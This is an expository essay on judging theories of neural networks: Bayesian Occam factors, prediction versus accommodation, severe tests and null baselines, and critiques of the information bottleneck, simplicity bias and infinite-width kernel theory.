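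For the two exponents, the Bayesian calculation can disagree with Akaike's criterion. Suppose each exponent could have been anywhere between 0 and 1. The data are about 9.5 times as probable under the best fit with separate exponents, 0.30 and 0.33, as under the best fit with a shared exponent. But the data narrow the difference between the exponents to an effective width of about 0.0355, so the calculation penalises the extra exponent by a factor of about 28. The data therefore favour the shared exponent by about 3 to 1. If the researcher had known beforehand that both exponents lay between 0.2 and 0.4, the penalty would have been only 5.6, and the data would have favoured separate exponents by 1.7 to 1.

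MacKay accepts that the answer depends on such assumptions, but says they matter less in larger problems with more data. With four times as much data and the same fitted exponents, separate exponents would raise the likelihood of the best fit by a factor of about 8,100. The penalty for using them would be a factor of 56 with the wide range and 11 with the narrow one, so separate exponents would be favored with either range.

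The Occam factor also handles Boué's number better than a parameter count does. The data narrow that number from a range of 1 to a width of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, which gives a penalty of 2⁴⁰⁰, while the total penalty for the straight line's two parameters is only about 2³². In bits, these penalties are the parameters' description lengths, 400 and about 32. MacKay shows that comparing models by description length can reproduce the Bayesian comparison if the researcher chooses the precision of the parameters well.

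Priors over whole theories still matter. MacKay's *Bayesian Interpolation* (1992) discusses the "Sure Thing" hypothesis that the data were bound to be exactly what they were. It has no free parameters and fits perfectly, so no Occam factor counts against it. We reject it because it belongs to an immense class of similar hypotheses, one for each possible dataset, so each deserves only a tiny prior. The Bayesian calculation also compares only the theories that someone has proposed, so it can't show that all of them are false.

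### Whether it matters when a fact became known

Philosophers say a theory accommodates facts when it fits facts that were already known when the theorist built it. They disagree about whether successful prediction supports a theory more than accommodation does. The survey *State of the field* explains that they now usually count a fact as predicted if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if somebody had already observed it.

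Bayes' rule gives some reason to think it doesn't matter whether a theory came before or after the data. The probability of a dataset under a theory is the probability of the first result, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. MacKay describes this as summing up how well the theory predicted all the data, starting from scratch. The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone thought of the theory. John Maynard Keynes likewise called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary" in 1921. He thought people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other reasons to believe it, and that these reasons make it more credible.

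At the other extreme, Ronald Giere argued that facts can't support a theory built to fit them, because they had no chance of refuting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample by Deborah Mayo. Suppose a teacher calculates the average of a class's test scores and hypothesizes that this is the class's average. The teacher built the hypothesis from the scores, but the hypothesis could hardly have fitted them if it were false.

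Mayo's own criterion is severity. A test is severe to the extent that the hypothesis would be unlikely to pass if it were false. She contrasts the test scores with a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. If a researcher checks 100 pairs of unrelated quantities and each pair has a 5 per cent chance of looking related, about five will. Proposing a theory to explain those five does not severely test it, because the researcher would probably have found some correlations to explain even though the quantities are unrelated.

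John Worrall attributes the problem to free parameters. In his example, a physicist uses the pattern of light and dark bands from sodium light to calculate its wavelength. The pattern then supports the wave theory with that wavelength only if there is independent evidence for the wave theory. But once the physicist has fixed the wavelength, the theory predicts the results of other experiments, and those results can support it unconditionally. In the same way, if a theory predicts the same exponent for texts and pictures, measurements on texts can fix its value, but only measurements on pictures can then test whether the two share it.

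Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. They imagine two scientists, Penny and Annie. Penny builds a theory from part of the data and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all the data. If we can see both theories and compute their Akaike scores, it doesn't matter that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie didn't. If we can't, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. How often each case arises depends on how scientists work, and Hitchcock and Sober take no position on it.

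Timing therefore matters mainly when we can't see how much freedom the theorist used. This problem is common in neural network research, where a theorist may try many architectures, datasets and definitions of compression before reporting the combination that works. The k in Akaike's formula counts only the parameters in the final theory, not those choices. A dated prediction made before the experiment rules them out as an explanation of the success. Advance timing adds much less when anyone can check that the derivation had no free parameters to adjust. For example, Mercury's motion strongly supported general relativity, although astronomers had known about that motion for decades.

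Advance prediction has a drawback too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument by Dellsen that accommodated data, which were known before the theory, are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated. Such data can't have been altered to fit the theory, whereas a scientist whose reputation depends on a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it.

### Five tests, from weaker to stronger

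Suppose a researcher proposes that a language model has a single direction for French in its activation space, and that it uses this direction to read, write and translate the language. This is a small unifying theory because it explains several abilities with one feature.

**Fit to known data.** The researcher finds the direction using 250 French and 250 English texts. If the activity space has 1,000 dimensions, some direction will almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researcher assigned texts to them by coin toss. A perfect fit therefore rules out almost nothing, though it would be much stronger evidence in a space of three dimensions.

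The researcher then tries the same direction on 100 held-out texts from the same collection. Guessing would get about 50 right, so overfitting alone can't explain a score of 95. But if the French texts in this collection are mostly about football and the English ones about cooking, a direction for football would also do well on the new texts.

**Extrapolation.** Legal contracts and love letters could reveal this mistake, because they are not about football or cooking in either language. If the direction still works on them, that rules out explanations that depend on peculiarities of the original collection. Extrapolating a formula means testing it outside the range of the data used to fit its parameters, as with the two loss formulas above. Passing the test is evidence against rivals whose predictions differ from the theory's in the new range, but little evidence against rivals that differ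 only further out.

**A new kind of fact**

The researcher found the direction by having the model read, but the theory also covers writing. It implies that the activity should move along the same direction when the model translates an English text into French. If the activity does, the theory passes a test of mutual-information unification, since what the researcher learned about reading helped predict something about writing. This result would rule out accounts that fit the reading data but predict nothing about writing.

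Successfully predicting a new kind of fact still doesn't show that every part of a theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that critics of scientific realism point to false claims that led to striking predictions, such as assumptions that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used to predict the position of Neptune. Some realists reply that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that produced it. A theorist who makes this reply has to identify those parts, preferably before later work shows which parts survive.

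So far, the researcher has only observed the model, and a direction could track French without affecting what the model does. To check whether it has an effect, the researcher can remove the direction from the model's activity as it runs. If the theory is right, the model should then write worse French but equally good English. That result would rule out the possibility that the direction is a mere by-product. It wouldn't show that the direction is the only one the model uses for French, or that removing it had no other effects.

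This order holds only if other things are equal, because the strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the result is under the theory than under its rivals (the likelihood ratio). An intervention that leaves the model unable to write any language is weaker evidence than a precise extrapolation, because almost any theory would predict some damage.

### Rivals and null baselines

To judge whether a theory would probably have failed a test if it were false, a researcher has to consider rival theories. In the French example, one rival is that the model uses one direction to recognise French and another to write it. This rival also passes the translation test, because the model reads the French it has already written as it translates, which moves its activity along the recognition direction. If both theories make the observed movement equally probable, the result doesn't favour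 either one.

Removing the direction can distinguish the two theories. Suppose it has a 0.9 probability of damaging the model's written French under the unifying theory, and a 0.1 probability under the rival. Damage to the French would then favour the unifying theory by a factor of 9. The researcher could have identified this as the better experiment in advance by writing down what each theory predicted.

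Alan Musgrave defined a fact as novel for a theory if it does not follow from the best available rival. The motion of Mercury is novel for Einstein's theory under this definition because it was not a straightforward consequence of Newton's. A theory's record of novel predictions therefore depends on how good its rivals are, and it shows little if the only rival is a weak one that nobody believes.

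A null baseline is the score a method gets when the structure it is meant to detect is absent. Guessing gives one baseline for the French direction, 50 per cent, but this may be too low because even a network with random weights turns "le" and "the" into different patterns of activity. If the researcher repeats the whole search on an untrained network and gets 90 of the 100 new texts right, the trained network's score of 95 is only weak evidence that training created a feature for French.

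The right baseline depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels on the texts shows how well the method can fit a pattern that isn't there. An untrained network shows how much of the score comes from the architecture and the input rather than from learning. For the intervention, the researcher can remove a random direction that changes the activity by the same amount, to see whether any disturbance of that size would damage the model's French.

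Baselines also help with Castellani and colleagues' argument from surprise. The argument depends on s, the probability that a unified theory would fit even if the viable theory were not unified. Researchers can sometimes measure something close to s. For example, they could build 20 networks that they know lack the structure and look for a unified account of each, using the same standards they apply to real networks. If they find a satisfying account of 19 of them, s is probably close to 1, and finding one for a real network should not surprise them.

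## The information bottleneck and the bias towards simple functions

Two theories of why trained networks do well on new data treat learning as a kind of compression. In the information bottleneck theory, each layer of a network discards unneeded details of the input. According to the theory of simplicity bias, training tends to produce functions with short descriptions. Researchers have tested both theories on small networks, with very different results.

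### The bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and his colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a general method for summarising data. Let X be an input, Y its label and T a summary of the input. A good summary has a low value of:

I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

Here I stands for mutual information in bits, and β sets how many bits about the input are worth keeping for one bit about the label. Suppose there are eight equally likely pictures, four of cats and four of ships. A summary that identifies the exact picture contains 3 bits about the input and 1 bit about the label. A summary that records only "cat" or "ship" contains 1 bit about each. With β = 2, the first summary scores 3 − 2 = 1, the second scores 1 − 2 = −1, and an empty summary scores 0. The second is the best of the three because it has the lowest score.

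In 2015, Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed treating each layer of a network as a summary of the input. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for every layer during training. Their network learned to answer yes or no to each of the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 binary inputs. Its layers had 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. The neurons used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each neuron's activity fell into. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points.

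Training seemed to have two phases. In a short fitting phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer compression phase, they lost information about the input but kept what they had about the label. Nothing in the loss rewarded compression, so Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step from a few examples. Once the error is small, the random differences between these estimates are larger than their average, so the weights move mostly at random. They argued that this random movement erases information about the input that the network doesn't need for a low error, and they believed that this compression largely explains why networks don't overfit.

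Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby also reported that the trained layers came close to the best possible trade-off between the two kinds of information, and that networks with more layers compressed faster, which would explain why depth helps. The theory would thus unify the course of training, the success of networks on new data, the benefit of depth and the role of noise, using two numbers per layer. It also linked these facts, so if it was right, the onset of noisy steps should predict the onset of compression, and compression should predict success on new data. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby were convinced that their findings were general, and expected the transitions to be even sharper in larger networks.

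### Testing the links

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested each of these links in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). They reproduced the original result with the original code, then replaced tanh with ReLU, a more popular function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This network also did well on new data, but the information about the input in its ReLU layers only rose. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, and with other ways of estimating the information.

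A single neuron is enough to explain the contrast. Suppose it multiplies a standard normal input by a weight and applies tanh. With 30 bins, every value above about 1.68 before tanh lands in the top bin, and every value below about −1.68 lands in the bottom one. If the weight is 1, about 9 per cent of inputs land in these two bins. If the weight is 100, about 99 per cent do, and knowing the bin then tells us little more than the input's sign, which is about 1 bit of information. As the weight grows, the measured information rises at first and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so a larger weight spreads the positive inputs over more bins and the information keeps rising.

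This neuron is a null baseline for the compression phase. It learns nothing, yet its measured information about the input rises and falls as in the original experiment. Since weights tend to grow during training, we should expect a tanh network to produce the same curve whether or not the theory is true, so the curve is hardly evidence for it.

Saxe and colleagues next tested whether networks that compress also do better on new data. They used linear networks, which leave out the nonlinear function, because for these the researchers could calculate both the information and the error on new data exactly. They still had to assume some noise in the layers to make the information finite. The linear network did well on new data in one experiment, but overfit badly in another, where they matched the number of training examples to the size of the network. They also made the original tanh network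 overfit by training it on only 30 per cent of the data.

| Network | Did the information about the input fall? | Did the network do well on new data? |
|---|---|---|
| tanh, original amount of data | Yes | Yes |
| tanh, 30 per cent of the data | Yes | No |
| Linear, first experiment | No | Yes |
| Linear, second experiment | No | No |

All four combinations occurred, so compression can't be what separates networks that generalise from those that don't.

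To test the role of noise, Saxe and colleagues calculated each step from all the training examples at once, which makes training deterministic. The tanh networks compressed about as much as before. The shift from steady to noisy gradients also appeared in networks that never compressed. They also found a gap in the original argument. The noise makes it uncertain which weights a training run will end with, but the theory requires uncertainty about which input produced a given pattern of activity in one trained network.

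They did find a more modest kind of compression. When they gave a linear network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, its information about the useless inputs eventually fell. But this happened while the network was fitting the useful inputs, not in a later phase, and its total information about the input did not fall.

### What the experiments had measured

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, raised a more basic problem. The original network is deterministic, and with almost any weights, each of the 4,096 patterns produces different activity in every layer, even if the differences are tiny. The exact activity therefore identifies the pattern, so every layer contains the full 12 bits of information about the input. If the inputs vary continuously instead, the information is infinite. Either way, it cannot fall during training.

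The curves fell because the bins were wide. When Goldfeld and colleagues narrowed them, the curves flattened out near 12 bits. To find out what the wide bins had measured, they trained networks with random noise in every neuron, which makes the information finite and lets it change. With small amounts of noise, these networks made about as many errors on handwritten digits as ordinary ones. In a noisy version of the original tanh network, the information did fall, and it fell when inputs with the same label moved close together in the activity space, which is the clustering that the wide bins had measured.

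Training does cause clustering, but clustering did not explain success on new data either. When Goldfeld and colleagues added a constraint on the weights that prevented tight clusters, compression disappeared and accuracy on new data was 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the loss on new data began to rise late in training while two of the layers were still compressing. The difference in accuracy is small and comes from one toy task, so it doesn't show that compression is harmful. But if networks generalised because of compression, preventing it should have made this network noticeably worse.

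The information in a layer doesn't determine how well a network generalises, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a network multiplies a normally distributed input with variance 1 by one weight and then by another. It outputs the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. To calculate the information between the two multiplications, we assume noise of variance 1 at that point. The first network then has ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits about the input, and the second has ½ log₂(100 + 1) = 3.3 bits. Yet the two networks must do equally well on new data, because they give the same output for every input. Saxe and colleagues describe a whole family of linear networks with this property.

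### Replies and a proof

Tishby and his colleague anticipated part of this problem. The 2017 paper has a section on "the crucial role of noise", which explains that mutual information can't distinguish simple deterministic functions from complex ones and proposes treating the outputs of neurons as probabilities. This makes mutual information meaningful in principle, but neither the probabilities nor the bins affected how their network's hidden layers worked.

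Other researchers defended the compression phase. ReLU activity can grow without limit during training, so bins or noise of a fixed size become relatively finer and may hide compression. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) adjusted the measurement to the size of each layer's activity and found compression in some networks whose activation functions don't level off. Goldfeld and colleagues also built a tiny network of this kind that compressed, so saturation is not the only cause of compression. But Chelombiev and colleagues found that the amount of compression varied widely between random starting points, and that only compression in the last layer went with better generalisation. With their method, the researcher also chooses the size of the noise, which affects whether any compression appears.

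The theory also lacked a proof that compression helps. In 2019, Tishby and two colleagues conjectured that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network trained on n examples satisfies:

generalisation gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n]

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) explains that this fails when the network learns T from the same examples. Imagine a network that stores the labels of 10,000 training pictures, half cats and half ships, and answers "cat" to any other picture. If T is the network's answer, it contains at most 1 bit of information about the input. By the formula, the gap between the error rates on new and training pictures should then be less than 2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The real gap is about 50 points, because the network makes no errors on the training pictures and gets half of the new ones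 wrong.

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved a bound that avoids this problem. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, it is:

generalisation gap ≤ √[(I(X;T given Y) + I(encoder; training data) + 1) / n]

The first term measures the information the layer retains about the input beyond its label. The second measures how much information the encoder, the part of the network that computes T, stores about the particular training examples. The network that stores 10,000 labels holds about 10,000 bits of this information, so the bound no longer guarantees anything about it.

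The bound also accounts for the arbitrary choice of bins. Wider bins lower the measured information but add a penalty for treating different activities as the same, so widening them doesn't automatically improve the result.

A low value of the right-hand side guarantees a small gap, but the gap can also be small when the value is high, so Kawaguchi and colleagues call compression one way to control the gap, "not the only or necessary way". The bound is therefore compatible with every row of the table above, but for the same reason it doesn't explain why networks that don't compress do well.

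In 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gap correlated at 0.71 with a measure of the first term alone and at 0.85 with a measure of both terms. This favours the revised theory over the old one, but the advantage depends on the statistic. When the correlation was computed on ranks instead, the average information about the input across layers alone reached 0.848, and the best combined measure reached 0.863. As in the earlier work, the measurements required adding noise to the activity.

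The counterexamples known by 2018 still show that none of the original claims can hold for networks in general. The bottleneck remains useful as a training method, though. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes networks with built-in noise and a loss that penalises information about the input. These networks resisted images designed to fool them better than deterministic ones did. This doesn't show that ordinary networks compress their inputs without such a penalty.

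### A bias towards simple functions

Simplicity bias concerns the function a network computes from input to output, regardless of what happens in its layers. The cleanest experiments use Boolean functions, which return yes or no for a list of binary inputs. Seven inputs allow 128 patterns, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions. If a network trains on 64 of the patterns, 2⁶⁴ functions (about 18 billion billion) fit the training data perfectly, and most of them get only about half of the other patterns right. A network that does much better must be more likely to arrive at some of these functions than others.

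Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested for a bias towards simple functions in 2018 by setting a network's weights at random, without training it, and recording which function the network computed. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its complexity by how far a compression algorithm could shorten the string. A function's probability of appearing fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, so simple functions appeared far more often than complex ones.

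Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), then weakened the bias towards simple functions by giving tanh networks larger initial weights, so that small changes in the input could produce large changes in the output. They used Bayes' rule to combine how often functions appear in random networks with how well functions of each complexity fit the training data. This accurately predicted which functions the networks would reach through stochastic gradient descent. When the function to be learned was simple, networks with a weaker bias did worse on new patterns.

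This is better evidence than the bottleneck originally had, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed with it. They could also explain how strong the bias has to be. The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions would far outweigh the simple ones unless the probability of each function fell at about the same rate. But the bias helps only if the data come from a simple function, so it explains success on new data only together with that assumption about the world. Sterkenburg and colleagues complained that talk of simplicity tends to hide such assumptions.

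Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict which features a network will rely on. They suppose that a network trained on N examples behaves as if it were minimising:

bits to describe the rule + N × average bits to correct the rule's prediction for one label

Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label to correct, while a more accurate rule takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The first rule has the lower total until N reaches 900/0.4 = 2,250 examples, and the second has the lower total after that. The theory therefore predicts that the network will switch rules at that dataset size.

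They tested this by training networks to classify pictures of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable clue. Each picture could also contain one of a set of small watermarks, which were reliable clues in the training data but took many bits to describe, because the network had to learn each one separately. In one series of experiments, networks trained on few pictures relied on colour and those trained on more relied on shape. In another, networks switched from relying on shape to relying on watermarks as the training data increased. More data can therefore make a network perform worse in new conditions, where the watermarks may be missing or different.

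The theory also predicted that networks would abandon colour sooner if it was a less reliable clue, and turn to watermarks later if there were more of them to learn. Both happened, and across all the experiments the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, real networks moved gradually from one feature to the other, not all at once as the theory predicted. Marty and colleagues also note that their theory compares rules that use entirely separate features, whereas in most real tasks a network can combine several partly useful ones.

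How much the correlation shows depends on how they defined description length. To estimate it for colour, for example, they trained networks on datasets of increasing size in which only colour was informative, and added up how much worse the networks trained on less data predicted than the one trained on the most. A feature is simple in this sense if networks can learn it from few examples. The theory therefore uses how quickly networks learn each feature alone to predict how they behave when several features compete. This is still mutual-information unification, and the predictions could easily have failed.

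This result is less impressive as evidence that networks compress, because a simpler theory also predicts a switch between features, perhaps at similar dataset sizes. According to that theory, a network relies on whichever feature would let it predict best with the number of examples it has. An experiment in which the two theories predicted switches at very different dataset sizes would be a more severe test than a high correlation.

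### From simple networks to simple theories

A bias towards simple functions would support simple theories of networks only if networks that compute simple functions do so in simple ways. The two linear networks above show that networks can compute the same function with different internal activity, and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a more vivid example.

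Kumar and colleagues took small networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each network calculates the colour of a point in the picture from the point's position, and one of them draws a skull. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same architecture to draw the same skull. The two pictures were almost identical, but the networks produced them very differently. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could open or close the skull's mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that did not correspond to any part of a skull. They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation.

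Someone who saw only the pictures might guess that each network has one part for the mouth and another for the eyes. That guess is much closer to the truth for the evolved network than for the other one. Because both networks draw the same skull, the picture gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between this neat account and a tangled one, and a bias towards simple pictures would not change that. The example doesn't show that most networks are tangled, because these networks are tiny and each draws only one picture. Kumar and colleagues only hypothesize that large models have the same problem.

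Simplicity also depends on the language of description. A Boolean function that outputs 1 when an odd number of its seven inputs are 1 can be described in one short sentence if the language has a word for "odd", but if the language can only list the input combinations that produce a 1, the description needs 64 cases with seven conditions each. Mathematicians have proved that switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes any description length by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This number hardly matters for a huge dataset. But a theory of neural networks may take up only a page, so the translation program can easily be longer than the difference in length between two rival theories.

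Simplicity bias also favours rules that are short in the learner's language, which differs from the language in which researchers write theories. Marty and colleagues point out that a rule's description length depends on the learner, because the learning algorithm may already contain knowledge that shortens the description. For example, a network may quickly learn to recognise fur from thousands of slight regularities in the pixels, even though nobody could state them briefly. But networks often struggle to learn whether a long list contains an odd number of 1s, although that rule is easy to state.

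Simplicity bias supports some more limited inferences. Suppose a network has trained on a few hundred pictures in which colour and shape both predict the label, and earlier experiments have shown that such networks learn colour from far fewer examples than shape. We have good reason to expect this network to rely on colour. Norton would accept this appeal to simplicity, since it rests on facts about how these networks learn. But the inference is only about which feature the network uses, and a researcher who wants to know how the network detects colour still has to examine its internal workings.

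## Infinitely wide networks and what they say about real ones

Experiments refuted several of the bottleneck theory's claims about real networks. The theory of infinitely wide networks starts from theorems instead. A network's width is the number of neurons in each hidden layer between input and output. As the width grows without limit, the mathematics of training becomes simpler, much as a gas of 10²⁰ molecules is easier to describe than a gas of a hundred. Nobody disputes the theorems, so the question is how much we can learn from them about networks that people can build.

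### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that training an extremely wide network amounts to a much simpler method called kernel regression. The argument is easiest to follow if we first approximate the network near its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for input x. The list g(x) gives, for each weight, the rate at which the output for x changes as that weight changes. The dot means multiplying matching entries of two lists and adding the products. This linearised network is a simple function of its weights, though it can be a complicated function of the input.

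The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs:

K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

Suppose a network has only two weights, and g is (3, 1) for one picture of a cat, (2, 2) for another cat and (−1, 3) for a ship. The kernel is then 8 between the two cats and 0 between the first cat and the ship. A training step that raises the output for the first cat moves the weights in the direction (3, 1). This also raises the output for the second cat but leaves the output for the ship unchanged.

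If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, a small step of gradient descent changes the output for any input x by:

change in f(x) = −η × Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The weights no longer appear, so if K stays fixed, we can calculate the whole course of training without tracking them.

In an ordinary network K does change, because g depends on the weights. Width prevents this by keeping each weight's movement small. In a network with a single hidden layer of m neurons, the output is the sum of the neurons' contributions divided by √m. At the start, the m random contributions mostly cancel and add up to about √m, so the output is about 1. Changing one weight by 1 changes the output by only about 1/√m, so training moves each weight by only about 1/√m. But these movements all push the output in the same direction, so together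 they change it by about m × (1/√m) × (1/√m) = 1.

With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01 while the output changes by about 1. K is an average over all the neurons, and none of them has changed much, so K hardly changes. Averaging over so many neurons also makes K almost independent of the random starting weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that K is fixed in the limit of infinite width, for networks with any number of layers.

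### What the kernel made solvable

With K fixed, the errors on the training examples split into independent patterns, each with its own rate λ. After time t, a fraction e^(−λt) of each pattern remains. At t = 3, for example, about 0.2 per cent of a pattern with rate 2 remains, compared with 74 per cent of a pattern with rate 0.1. Jacot and colleagues suggest that this is why stopping early can reduce overfitting, since the slow patterns may be mostly noise.

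If the outputs start at zero, the fully trained network predicts:

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

The constants cᵢ make the formula give the right label for every training example. This is kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with each training example.

The result was attractive because it connected neural networks to a method that mathematicians understood much better. It also addressed two puzzles. The first was why large networks usually fit their training data, even though the loss is a complicated function of the weights and gradient descent might be expected to get stuck. In the limit, the loss is a bowl-shaped function of the outputs, and under mild conditions on K training reaches the bottom. The second puzzle was that networks can fit random labels and still do well on real data. Researchers already knew that kernel methods can do both.

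In an infinitely wide network, the kernel K determines both how fast the network learns each pattern and what it will predict for every new picture, which is mutual-information unification. K depends only on the architecture and the scale of the starting weights, so a researcher can calculate it before training without fitting any free parameters.

But the theorem doesn't show that real networks are close to the limit. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a version for finite networks that are wide enough. With ten hidden layers, it guarantees that K starts within about 10 per cent of its limiting value only if each layer has roughly 10⁶/0.1⁴, or ten billion, neurons, leaving out constants and a logarithm. Narrower networks may also be close to the limit, but that has to be measured.

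### Where real networks differ

In this limit, each hidden neuron responds to a given picture in almost the same way after training as before. The network therefore keeps its random initial representation and learns no features. Real networks clearly do learn features, so the theory leaves out something important, but it could still have predicted their accuracy.

Arora and colleagues tested this by finding an efficient way to calculate the kernel for convolutional networks, then comparing the kernels with real networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. Some of the networks used pooling, which here means averaging each feature over the whole image before the final layer.

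| Layers | Plain network | Its kernel | Network with pooling | Its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel classified 77.4 per cent of new pictures correctly, ten percentage points more than the previous record for a method of this kind. With three layers, the kernels beat the networks. But the plain network improved by almost 16 points between 3 and 21 layers, while its kernel stayed at about 65 per cent. The kernel therefore did not predict how much depth helps a plain network. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits that the infinite-width limit leaves out.

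A gap of about six points between the deeper networks with pooling and their kernels may be acceptable for an approximation, but the size and even the direction of the gap depend on the amount of data. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019), a kernel trained on 320 CIFAR-10 pictures reached 36.6 per cent accuracy, against 33.2 per cent for ResNet-34, a standard image network. With 1,280 pictures, ResNet-34 could do better than the kernel.

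Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly the errors of a convolutional network and its infinite-width kernel fall as the training set grows. The task was to tell dogs from horses in synthetic pictures resembling CIFAR-10. With n training examples, the network's error fell as n^(−0.307) and the kernel's as n^(−0.213). To halve its error, the network needs about 10 times as much data and the kernel about 26 times as much, so the gap between them widens as data are added. The gap persisted when they made the network four times narrower or sixteen times wider.

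They also varied the width while keeping the training set size fixed. As the networks became wider, their accuracy first improved, then fell towards the kernel's. The networks approached the limit as the theorem predicts, but the most accurate ones were far from it.

Another experiment showed that K changes during training, which the infinite-width limit misses. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between a thousand and about a million pictures, calculated each network's kernel after training, and used that kernel to learn from only 500 pictures. The more pictures a network had trained on, the better its kernel worked. If K had stayed fixed, training would have made no difference.

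A physicist would usually correct for such discrepancies by adding terms to the limit. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the ratio of depth to width controls the leading corrections. For a network with 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, this ratio is only 0.01. But Vyas and colleagues found that adding higher-order terms to the kernel was not enough to match their trained networks.

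The equivalence with kernels holds when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually much smaller. When two quantities are both large, the order of the limits can matter. For example, suppose some property of a network equals n/(n + m), where n is the number of examples and m is the width. It goes to 0 if we make the width infinite first, and to 1 if we make the number of examples infinite first. A theorem about one of these limits may not help us understand a network near the other.

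### A second infinite limit

Infinitely wide networks can learn features if we divide the sum of the neurons' contributions by the number of neurons, m, instead of √m, and adjust the learning rate to match. With 10,000 neurons, changing one contribution by 1 then changes the output by 0.0001. To change the output by 1, the contributions must change by about 1 each, however wide the network is, so the hidden activity changes substantially during training.

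Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to deep networks and called the resulting rules maximal update parametrisation, or µP. These rules specify how each layer's starting weights and learning rate should change with width. Simon and colleagues explain that any scaling that neither stops learning nor makes it diverge leads to one of two kinds of limit. In one, the features stay fixed during training, and in the other they change.

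A small experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows that both kinds of behaviour also occur in finite networks. They trained a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied its output by 30, the loss still fell but the weights barely moved. The kernel theory therefore describes some real networks well, but not most networks that people train from scratch. Simon and colleagues, who include Jacot, now say that the kernel limit is probably "not the right one to study".

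µP also makes a practical prediction. If a training step has about the same effect on a neuron at every width, the best learning rate for a narrow network should also be nearly the best for a wide one. This is worth a lot of money, because engineers can't afford to train a very large model many times to find a good learning rate.

In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion, about 170 times as many. The large model beat the published results for OpenAI's GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the training.

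Nobody had searched for the best learning rate at 6.7 billion parameters, so a good result at that size doesn't show that the transferred rate was the best one. Researchers could check this directly in smaller models by trying many learning rates at each width. Under the usual scaling, the best rate fell as the networks became wider, while under µP it stayed nearly constant. This favours µP over the assumption that engineers must find a new learning rate at every size. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) found that transfer also worked in most of the language model variants it tested, but not all.

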